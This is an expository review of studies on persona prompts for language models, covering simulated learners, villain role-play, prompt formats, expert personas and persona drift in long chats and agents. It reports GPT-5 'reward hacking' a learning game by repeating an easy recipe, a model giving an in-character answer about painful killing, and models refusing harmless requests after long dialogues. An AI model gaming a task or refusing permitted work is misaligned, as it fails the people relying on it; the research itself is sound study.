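Most people are less efficient than a language model at some tasks, but that doesn't make them poor learners. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 175 people and several models played a game in which they brewed six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose a potion, tried some ingredients, and found out whether they were right. The game was followed by an unannounced test on all the recipes.

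People moved between potions and gradually learned several recipes, while GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept making it. GPT-5 stayed with the same potion from one round to the next 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. This gave it an 87% success rate during the game, against 40% for people. In the surprise test, however, it got only 22% right, and people got 64%.

The researchers then told the models to act as the human participants, who were university students, and described the original study's conditions. GPT-5 now stayed with the same potion 95% of the time, succeeded in 88% of rounds and scored 23% in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed with the same potion about as often as people did (53%), but with the persona this fell to 33%. It also began cycling through all six potions in a fixed order, completing 10.3 cycles on average, compared with 2.0 for people.

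Unlike the weak-pupil prompt, this one relied on the models to infer how the people it described would behave. GPT-5 may therefore have failed because it lacked information about how those people behave, rather than because its training resisted the prompt. The researchers call its strategy reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy way to succeed instead of doing the task as intended. Reinforcement learning could well produce this behaviour, but the experiment did not compare models before and after such training. Even Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, differed from people on most measures, so a better prompt might not be enough.

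### Playing a villain

Post-training also teaches models to be honest and considerate, traits that villains lack. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models play bad characters less convincingly than good ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort characters from novels into four moral levels. Level 1 characters are moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Level 2 characters are flawed but good. Level 3 characters are egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Level 4 characters are villains, such as the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon. The test used 200 characters from each level, in 325 scenes.

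The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and let it continue the story. Another language model then listed every departure from the character and gave each a penalty from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to go wrong.

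One scene features Maeve, a fairy queen who gets her way through charm and deceit. The judge gave GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, one penalty of 4 for making her reckless at one point. Before the bonus for speaking, its score was 5 − 2 − 0.4 = 2.6. Claude Opus 4.1 had her give away a secret and then snarl with rage, for penalties of 5 and 3, which gives 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across all models, moral paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The order was the same whether the prompt told the model it was the character or was playing the character. Letting models reason first did not help; their average for villains went from 2.59 to 2.57.

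The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, about as large as the formula's bonus for speaking four more times. If models spoke less often as villains, the bonus could account for some of the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. Their evidence is that characters with negative traits drew higher penalties (3.41 on average) than those with neutral (3.23) or positive ones (3.16). Among villains, the hypocritical, the deceitful and the selfish each had an average penalty above 3.5. But loyal villains averaged 3.74, although there were only 23 of them, and loyal paragons (3.43) drew higher penalties than cruel villains (3.33). Safety training doesn't obviously explain the penalties for loyal characters, since no safety rule discourages loyalty. Each character also has several traits but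 only one score, so these averages can't show which trait raised the penalty.

Training to refuse harmful requests also doesn't easily explain where scores dropped most. They fell by 0.43 between flawed but good characters and egoists, and by only 0.09 between egoists and villains. A model can play an egoist who talks his way out of a debt without writing anything dangerous. A general habit of being agreeable and helpful would explain the pattern better. So might pretraining, if villains are as rare in its data as in the novels the researchers used, where they made up 2.6% of the characters.

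Chatbots that people like in general are not necessarily good at playing villains. The researchers compared chatbots' scores for playing villains with their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two anonymous answers. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning came fourteenth for villains and shared first place on Arena. Across the 18 entries in the researchers' table, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.04. All 18 were fairly strong chatbots with similar Arena scores, so a wider range of models might show a closer link.

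Yi and colleagues also see a particular weakness in models known for strict safety training, above all the Claude family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of any model for flawed but good characters, 3.37, but fell 0.81 to 2.56 for villains, while the average model fell 0.52. But xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same for villains, 2.54, and Qwen3-max scored lowest, at 2.33. Strict safety training may contribute, but models can evidently play villains badly for other reasons.

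### Which habits should a prompt be able to override?

Critics of rigid defaults have different uses in mind. Yi and colleagues argue that a model confined to good behaviour writes poor antagonists and has a limited grasp of how people deal with one another. Senthil Kumar and colleagues point to "learning by teaching", in which pupils improve their own understanding by explaining a mistake to a weaker classmate. A simulated classmate has to make mistakes for this to work. Other critics want models to represent a plurality of views. According to the potion study, if every simulated respondent resembles the median participant, minorities and sharply opposed groups disappear from the results, even though they often drive what happens in society.

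Zhang and colleagues argue that users will always have some needs that post-training did not anticipate, and that a model that handles strange requests well should also handle those needs. They compare their questions, such as a request for three sentences with exactly six typing errors, to those in an IQ test, which hardly anyone meets in daily life.

However, developers want to keep some defaults out of a prompt's reach, because trained resistance is one of their safeguards. Making models follow every reversed instruction would weaken it. Matching human behaviour is also not always desirable. The potion study's second experiment used a game in which people tend to stick with a goal after it is no longer worth pursuing. A model standing in for participants in a psychology study should reproduce this bias, but an assistant helping someone plan a career should avoid it.

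No single rule about writing wrong answers works in every case. A teacher who asks a model for mistakes a pupil might make knows that they are mistakes, so nobody is deceived. If a company's system prompt told the model to give customers wrong answers, the same answers could mislead them. The difference is whether the reader knows the answers are wrong, and the text a model is given doesn't always show this. Resistance to writing falsehoods therefore does some good in the company's case and some harm in the teacher's.

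Yi and colleagues want developers to train models to distinguish harmful content from the portrayal of a harmful character. The line is often clear. Joffrey's threats harm nobody outside the story, while a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous even if a character recites it. A villain's manipulation is a harder case, because a persuasive lie written for a character could also be used to deceive a real person. But very little in these experiments comes near that line. Developers wouldn't need to prevent typing errors, missing bullet points, doubled sums or repetitive potion-making for safety reasons.

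### Telling refusal from inability

A low score can mean that a safeguard worked or that the model can't do the task. The experiments only partly separate these possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 32 times and kept the best answer. Four of them reached scores close to or above 90, and the researchers conclude that the tasks are within the models' abilities. This probably overstates the case, because the judge is right only 98% of the time, and keeping the best of many answers selects for errors in the model's favour. If every failed attempt had an independent 2% chance of passing by mistake, a model would have a 48% chance of passing at least once in 32 attempts on a question it could never get right. Judges probably repeat the same errors on the same question, which would reduce the effect. Even allowing for these errors, the models seem able to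 do much better than they do on the first attempt.

Individual failures also differ in ways that an average score doesn't show. Claude 4 Opus was asked for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors, and it put four in the last sentence ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"). The benchmark counts this as a failure, but the model had no trouble abandoning correct spelling and only miscounted. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to describe 23 high-protein foods while strictly avoiding "bullet point format", and it wrote a numbered list. That is arguably not a bulleted list, so the model may have taken the instruction literally rather than fallen back on a habit.

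The villain experiment leaves the most room for doubt. Telling the model that it is an actor should make refusals less likely, but the main results score every response on one scale of fidelity and do not count refusals separately. Refusing to play a murderer and playing him clumsily could both lower the average. The one scene that Yi and colleagues describe in detail suggests clumsiness. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote openly hostile characters, with Maeve and her rival, King Erawan, trading insults, threats and shoves, but it failed to write two schemers who hide their intentions from each other. The researchers suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than open aggression. That is possible, but subtle manipulation is also harder to write than open aggression, and nothing in the scene shows that a model with looser safeguards would write it better.

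## How does the form of a persona prompt change adherence?

Rewording the prompt might help a model that plays a villain clumsily. The persona description can be two words or much longer, address the model as "you" or let the character speak as "I", and go in the system prompt or the user's message. Researchers measure the effect of these choices by keeping the persona the same and varying how the prompt presents it. The best format depends on how they define success, since a format that makes personas less stereotyped may not make their answers more accurate.

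### Labels, names and interviews

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine ways of giving a model the same demographic persona, based on the prompts in 47 earlier papers. A direct prompt says "You are a Hispanic woman", and a third-person prompt says "Think of a Hispanic woman". An interview prompt includes a short exchange in which the persona answers questions about itself, with answers such as "I identify as 'female'". Each of these three formats can describe the person in plain words, list labelled categories such as race and gender, or give only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", and leave the model to infer the rest.

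Lutz and colleagues had five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, write self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They then counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of a reference group (white people for ethnicity, men for gender). For Asian women, these included "petite" and "heritage". They treat a lower count as better because they argue that race and gender alone do not set real people's self-descriptions apart.

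In all five models, names and interviews produced the fewest marked words and reduced the differences between groups. Switching from "You are" to "Think of", or rephrasing a prompt within the same format, did not significantly change those differences. Format had its largest effect on which language the model wrote in. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions mainly in another language. With an interview prompt, the share was zero. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 8.3% with a direct prompt to 12.6% with an interview prompt, so interviews do not reduce language switching in every model.

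The models also answered 100 questions from Pew surveys, and the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between each persona's answer probabilities and the real group's answers. Random answers would give a distance of 0.25. OLMo-2-7B, the best model, averaged 0.14 when a direct prompt described the person in plain words and 0.12 when an interview gave the same description. Prompts with names stayed at 0.14 even in interview form.

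Lutz and colleagues conclude that both names and interviews improve representation, but only interviews made this model's survey answers more representative. A surname may reduce stereotypes partly because it conveys less. If a model doesn't infer the person's group from the name, it is less likely to exaggerate the group's features, but also less likely to reproduce the group's opinions. Some models did misread the names, taking "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", who was meant to be a Black American, for a history enthusiast from Paris.

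The mixture argument could explain why interviews succeed, since they contain sentences that the persona might say. However, the interview uses the first person and gives the model a dialogue to continue, while the direct prompt does neither, so the experiment does not show which of these two differences helped.

The choice of model mattered more than the format. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real answers than random answering would be. Llama was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, and real groups rarely agree that much.

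### Examples, length and placement

Worked examples show how a persona would do the task, whereas an interview only shows the persona speaking. Examples usually helped models speak for Reddit communities, but they made some models worse at playing weak pupils. They may help most when they supply something the model could not have guessed, such as a particular community's view of abortion.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote descriptions of 12 personas, most of them experts in a field, at three lengths and tested them on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, overall accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a model judge rates written answers from 1 to 10, the longest descriptions brought the largest gains, including 0.65 points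 for extracting information from a text. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a few answers can produce a gain of that size. Even so, a longer description may improve the presentation of an answer while making its content less reliable.

Fewer experiments have compared where the persona is placed. Hu and colleagues found that moving an expert persona between the system prompt and the user's message made a difference in Llama, which they describe as highly optimised for system prompts, but hardly any in Qwen or Mixtral. Lutz and colleagues always put the persona in the user's message, because most earlier studies had done so. They expect that models, particularly Gemma, would fall out of the role less often if the persona were in the system prompt, but they did not test this.

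### The wording of the task

The persona is only part of the prompt, and the wording of the question can matter more. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave five small open models 41 personas, such as a biologist, a chef and an old person, and had them answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, which control how much chance affects the choice of each token. This produced 48 settings. They then calculated three kinds of instability:

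- Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between any two settings.
- Outcome instability measures how much a persona's rank among the 41 changes. It is the standard deviation of the rank across settings, with more weight on settings in which the personas' accuracies differ more. The researchers multiply the average over personas by the typical spread in accuracy, so that swaps between nearly equal personas count for little.
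- Question instability is 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one setting), averaged over personas.

All three are 0 for a perfectly stable model.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Question instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
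| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

Accuracy alone can mislead. Qwen 2.5 7B's score hardly changed between settings, but of the questions it got right in at least one setting, it got fewer than half right in all 48. Question instability is a very strict measure, though. A model that answered every question correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 62% of them right in all 48 settings, so its question instability would be 38%.

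Rewording the question usually caused the most instability, and changing the temperature usually caused the least. Asking the model to explain its reasoning made results less stable than asking for the option number alone. The most stable persona format was a bare label, such as "a biologist", with no other words in the system prompt. Longer instructions, such as one to answer in strict accordance with the nature of the identity, were the least stable. These results measure stability rather than adherence, and the bare label may be stable partly because it has less effect on the model.

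In every model, the best and worst personas differed between a stable and an unstable setting. A difference in question phrasing alone could therefore lead two careful studies to disagree about which persona helps.

### The same persona in different tasks

A persona may also be much easier to recognise in one kind of writing than in another. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Each persona answered a standard questionnaire, wrote an 800-word personal story, wrote 20 Facebook updates, and answered eight casual questions, such as what music it liked. In a fifth task, a small model replied to each casual answer and the persona responded once more.

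GPT-4o judged which traits the free texts expressed. The researchers measured consistency by entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(x) · log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses that express trait x, and n is the number of possible traits. If all responses from a happy persona are happy, the entropy is 0. If nine out of ten are happy, it is 0.47, and if half are, it is 1. Llama 3.3 70B's average entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. The models had particular trouble playing antagonistic and careless characters, which fits the finding that they play egoists and villains less well.

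Questionnaires, stories and Facebook updates gave more consistent results than casual questions. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to the clarity of the tasks. A questionnaire asks about the trait directly, and the prompt for the Facebook updates instructed the model to reflect the persona's character and cover topics such as work and family. A casual question about music gives the model little chance to express a persona's conservative views. The second reply in the fifth task raised consistency slightly, because it gave the model more room to express the persona.

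Part of this pattern comes from the measure, which counts a neutral response as a random choice between the traits and so treats it as inconsistent. Suppose a left-wing persona answers eight questions, expresses left-wing views in two answers and doesn't mention politics in the other six. The neutral answers count half for each side, so the left-wing share is 5/8 and the entropy is 0.95, close to the 1 expected from tossing a coin, even though no answer was out of character. The second reply also gave the judge more text, so the persona may have become easier to identify without becoming more stable. Two turns are too few to show whether a persona fades over a long conversation.

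### Describing a character and acting as one

A questionnaire tests whether a model can describe itself in character. If the prompt calls the persona cautious, the model can pass by agreeing that it is careful. To act in character, it has to make the choices a cautious person would make, even when nobody mentions caution.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested both in 12 models in *The Personality Illusion*. To measure sycophancy under an agreeable persona, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether its answer changed. To measure risk-taking under a self-controlled persona, they used a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards bring gains and bad ones bring losses.

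The researchers also calculated how well each result predicted whether the model had received the persona. With one of their three ways of writing the prompt, a self-rated agreeableness one standard deviation higher raised the log odds of the persona by 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy raised the log odds by only 0.03. Across all three prompts, the change in log odds for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and risk-taking never reliably predicted the self-controlled persona.

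An agreeable person need not give in to a stranger about a moral dilemma, so this test of the persona may be too demanding. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours. Largely the same team took up this objection in a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to measure, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The table shows how well the answers on attitudes or intentions correlated with behaviour in three of the four tasks. In the last column, the models played 30 different characters.

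| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The specific questions predicted behaviour far better than a general personality test, whose correlations with behaviour were close to zero. For sycophancy, though, they did so only when the questionnaire was still in the context. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire itself influenced the behaviour. A model's stated intention becomes part of the text it continues, much like the answers in an interview prompt. The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers in the conditions where they stated a stronger intention to be unbiased.

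Personas made models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But in models whose self-descriptions no longer matched their behaviour, personas did not restore the match in any case. A developer who checks a persona by interviewing the model could therefore find the persona stable and distinctive without learning how the model will behave.

The gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave also exists without an assigned persona, even when the questions are written for language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, though the correlation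 for verbosity was 0.40. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models were asked which description best matched how they usually carry out everyday tasks. They picked their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

The simulated pupils show a similar gap between style and ability. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) tested three small reasoning models. A plain prompt that assigned them an educational level changed the style of their answers, but their accuracy stayed high, falling from 89.0% to 84.4% in Gemma 4, from 91.6% to 89.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 85.9% to 81.1% in OLMo 3.

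### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Telling a model to be a professor may not add to its knowledge, just as telling it to be a kindergartener may not remove much. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on six models with graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Personas such as a "world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy, and personas of experts from the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Many users expect expert personas to add knowledge, and according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages such prompts.

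Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often reduced accuracy too. A drop of a few percentage points matters to someone who wants correct answers, but it leaves the model far too capable for the role, so a model playing a kindergartener can still solve calculus.

The losses on MMLU in 2026 follow the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. They did not test this mechanism, and their results fit it imperfectly. They count logical reasoning among the abilities that personas damage, but on MT-Bench the expert persona raised the reasoning score by 0.40 and lowered the mathematics score by 0.10.

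One study compared expert personas with randomly chosen ones. In two models trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, every persona improved the answers on reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. The matching expert was hardly better than a random persona. The improvement in those models came from having extra text in the prompt, so comparing the expert only with no persona would have wrongly attributed the improvement to expertise.

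The main contrary evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which reports 12% to 44% higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks from prompts that combine a role with an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning step by step often improves accuracy by itself, so this gain does not show how much the role contributed. On present evidence, an expert persona is a reasonable way to ask for a professional tone or a structured answer, but it does not dependably improve factual accuracy.

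### What a prompt writer can rely on

Someone who wants a character's voice can usually get it with a short prompt and judge the result by reading a few samples. For simulated survey respondents, an interview is a sensible first format if real answers are available for comparison. A writer who needs correct facts should start without a persona and add one only if it improves the answers.

Asking a persona about itself is no substitute for testing the decisions or mistakes it has to make. The test should start in a new conversation, because an earlier questionnaire can change the behaviour. It should include the same task with no persona and with an irrelevant one, and vary the wording of both the task and the persona. Four versions of each already make 16 combinations, but testing only one could make an ordinary persona look like the best.

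The effects of a persona prompt's length, placement and examples depend on the model, and good results with one wording may not predict results with another. The prompt therefore needs a new test whenever it or the model changes. A persona that passes in its first reply may still fade after many turns.

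## How long does an assigned persona last in a conversation?

A persona can begin to fade within the first few exchanges, but traces of it can remain after more than a hundred. How long it lasts depends a lot on what the conversation is about. Researchers measure persona drift by asking a model the same test questions at several points in a conversation. They usually ask them in a copy of the conversation and then discard it, so that the questions don't influence what follows.

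### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one asking for joyful replies and one asking for replies in French. They then went back to each of the eight rounds, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and recorded the answer. A short program scored each answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B chat followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never received, presumably because the partner's messages gave it examples to imitate.

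When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Li and colleagues tracked the share of this weight that went to the system prompt. In Llama 2 7B, it stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They proposed that this attention decay contributes to the drift. But their plot covers one attention head in 12 conversations, in a smaller model than the one that had drifted, and they acknowledge that it shows only a correlation.

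Their remedy, split-softmax, replaces π, the share of attention on the system prompt, with πᵏ, where k lies between 0 and 1, and scales down the weight on all other tokens to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Split-softmax made the chatbot follow its prompt better but lowered its score on MMLU. For a similar loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better late in it.

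### A hundred rounds of conversation

When two chatbots talk, they influence each other, so this design can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the partner. *Persistent Personas?* avoids this problem by using fixed lists of user messages. Seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, tastes and plans. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Each dialogue lasted 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of conversations in a large collection of real chatbot use.

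The researchers generated each dialogue once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, and placed each shortened version before the test questions, because generating a new long dialogue for every question would have cost too much. The same question could follow 0, 11, 22 or more rounds of the same conversation with Lestat. They call this method dialogue conditioning, and it works with any existing set of test questions.

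A model judge rated the replies for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for avoiding remarks such as "as a language model". All three ratings fell over the dialogue, and they fell further in goal-oriented dialogues. In personality interviews, the models' scores moved away from the characters' reference scores and towards those of the same models without a persona. The longest dialogue took up 110,000 of the 262,000 tokens the model can process, so a full context window doesn't explain these changes. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared them at equal token counts. Larger models lost less of the persona, but none kept all of it.

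Some of the goal-oriented messages, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", invite the model to answer as an AI. The larger loss may therefore come partly from how people address chatbots, not just from completing a task.

Models with a persona also followed general instructions less well at first than models without one. In the interviews, this gap closed as the persona faded. In goal-oriented dialogues, answer quality eventually declined with or without a persona, so a long run of unrelated tasks seems to lower quality by itself. However, the judge for this test agreed with a human only slightly better than chance. IFBench provides stronger evidence because a program checks requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with personas were also less accurate on IFBench in most rounds.

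A model can become safer as its persona fades. At the start of its dialogue, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered in character when asked for the most painful way to kill a person, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused. Across the seven models, refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level of models without a persona. But after the interviews, the models also refused more harmless requests, such as one about staging a massacre for a television programme.

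The researchers searched for combinations of words that distinguish a model's answers in character from its default answers, to find out what the persona faded into. After the full hundred rounds of dialogue, they found 41% fewer of these combinations. The answers had become more like the default assistant's rather than more random, but more than half of the combinations remained.

### Do reminders help?

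In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four model judges saw only those four and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 on an established questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54.

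The short reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and to reflect it naturally. Another reminder repeated the entire persona description. A third was behaviour-specific and written by a separate model. That model compared each symptom's latest rating with its first, then wrote two to four sentences about what the student should show more or less of. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

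Reminders on the fixed schedule came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Triggered reminders could follow any rating from the second to the sixth, but only if the total had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating, when a reminder could first have an effect.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
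|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggering the reminders had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. A trigger can respond only after the score has moved, and this one led to more reminders. Models typically received four full-persona reminders or five short ones, compared with three reminders on the fixed schedule. When the researchers pooled all conversations, repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not significant for either severity of ADHD alone.

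Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per rating after the second rating, or 12 points in all. The other 8 points of the 20-point loss must have been lost before any reminder could help. A reminder after the first few messages might therefore be worthwhile, although the study didn't test one.

The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of the behaviour-specific method. The model that wrote those instructions saw the ratings of the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so the instructions were in effect tailored to that measure. A different measure of the persona might show a smaller benefit. The falling scores may also exaggerate the drift. A student who has already described forgetting their homework can move on to another subject without breaking character, but judges who see only the latest four messages will record fewer symptoms.

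### When the default assistant drifts

In long coding sessions, the persona a model may lose is often its default one. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions in which people had used models to read files, run commands and change code, sometimes over thousands of steps. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat may answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session the same model may choose Python and praise its instant feedback.

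A judge scored answers to five such questions from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is

Δ = (mean score after filler text) − (mean score after the real session)

The filler is meaningless text with the same length and pattern of turns, so the gap excludes the effect of a long context alone. A positive gap means drift. The main comparison used 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps and covered 23 models, seven of which are in the table.

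| Model | After filler | After session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The largest, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session. A gap near zero can arise in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B sounded like an assistant in both conditions, while Claude Opus 4.1 rarely did even after filler, which left little room for a drop. The session was also a transcript of Claude's work, so models from other companies were continuing another model's conversation.

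When Ding and colleagues extended the test to all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and judges from five model families disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. The size of the effect in any one model is therefore uncertain, but models clearly differ. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more, and in an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

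Drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. In the main runs, the models saw only a fixed amount of text from the session, which could have hidden a gradual increase, but runs with the full text showed the same pattern. Text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the model's own history, so the cause seems to be coding work in general.

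Coding tools periodically save room by replacing older parts of a session with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. Removing the old text might have reversed the drift if that text was the cause.

A short anchor prompt had a much larger effect. It describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then gives an example reply consisting of a single command. In Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the mean score from 1.54 to 2.91. Unrelated reminders in the same format, such as one about unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any structured interruption seems to help a little. Giving the anchor's instructions both before the session and just before the question raised it to 2.99. The anchor's effect lasted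 for about a hundred messages. However, its wording nearly dictates the answers that the judge rewards, so high scores after it show that the model follows a clear instruction but are weaker evidence about the state of its persona.

Naming a favourite language is harmless, but the same sessions also made models worse at following a formatting request. When asked for one command with no introduction, four Claude models were 18 to 53 percentage points less likely to comply after the real sessions than after filler. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them, although its drift gap was about zero, so broken formatting and persona drift need not occur together.

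### A persona that loses its place in the system prompt

"Paul" was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. Between its user's messages, automated "heartbeats" prompted it to check whether it had anything to do. In February 2026, its user greeted it on Discord, and it replied as if Paul were someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) reports that the failure never occurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including an exact replay of the incident. This result counted against Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona.

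The software added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one, although the conversation history stayed intact. This fault allowed an unusually clean experiment, in which the experimenter added the persona to the system prompt or left it out while keeping it in the conversation.

Each session contained 1 to 15 heartbeats, followed by the original greeting. None of the 20 sessions with the persona in every system prompt failed, while 37 of the 40 without it did. In the failed sessions, the agent referred to Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was talking to it, or answered with the code meant for heartbeats. A single heartbeat caused a failure in all ten sessions that had only one.

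Losing the system prompt did not always end the persona. When a conversation rich in details about Paul replaced the heartbeats, the persona held in all 20 sessions. Both the sender and the content of the messages changed, so this comparison doesn't show which one protected the persona. Restoring the persona to the system prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions tested. In a separate test, the agent switched mid-conversation from speaking about Paul to speaking as Paul in all five cases.

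An agent could also talk normally after losing its persona. In the original incident, the agent began to talk normally again after the user contradicted it, but the same correction worked in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona in the system prompt. He revised the categories used for these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave nearly the same result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

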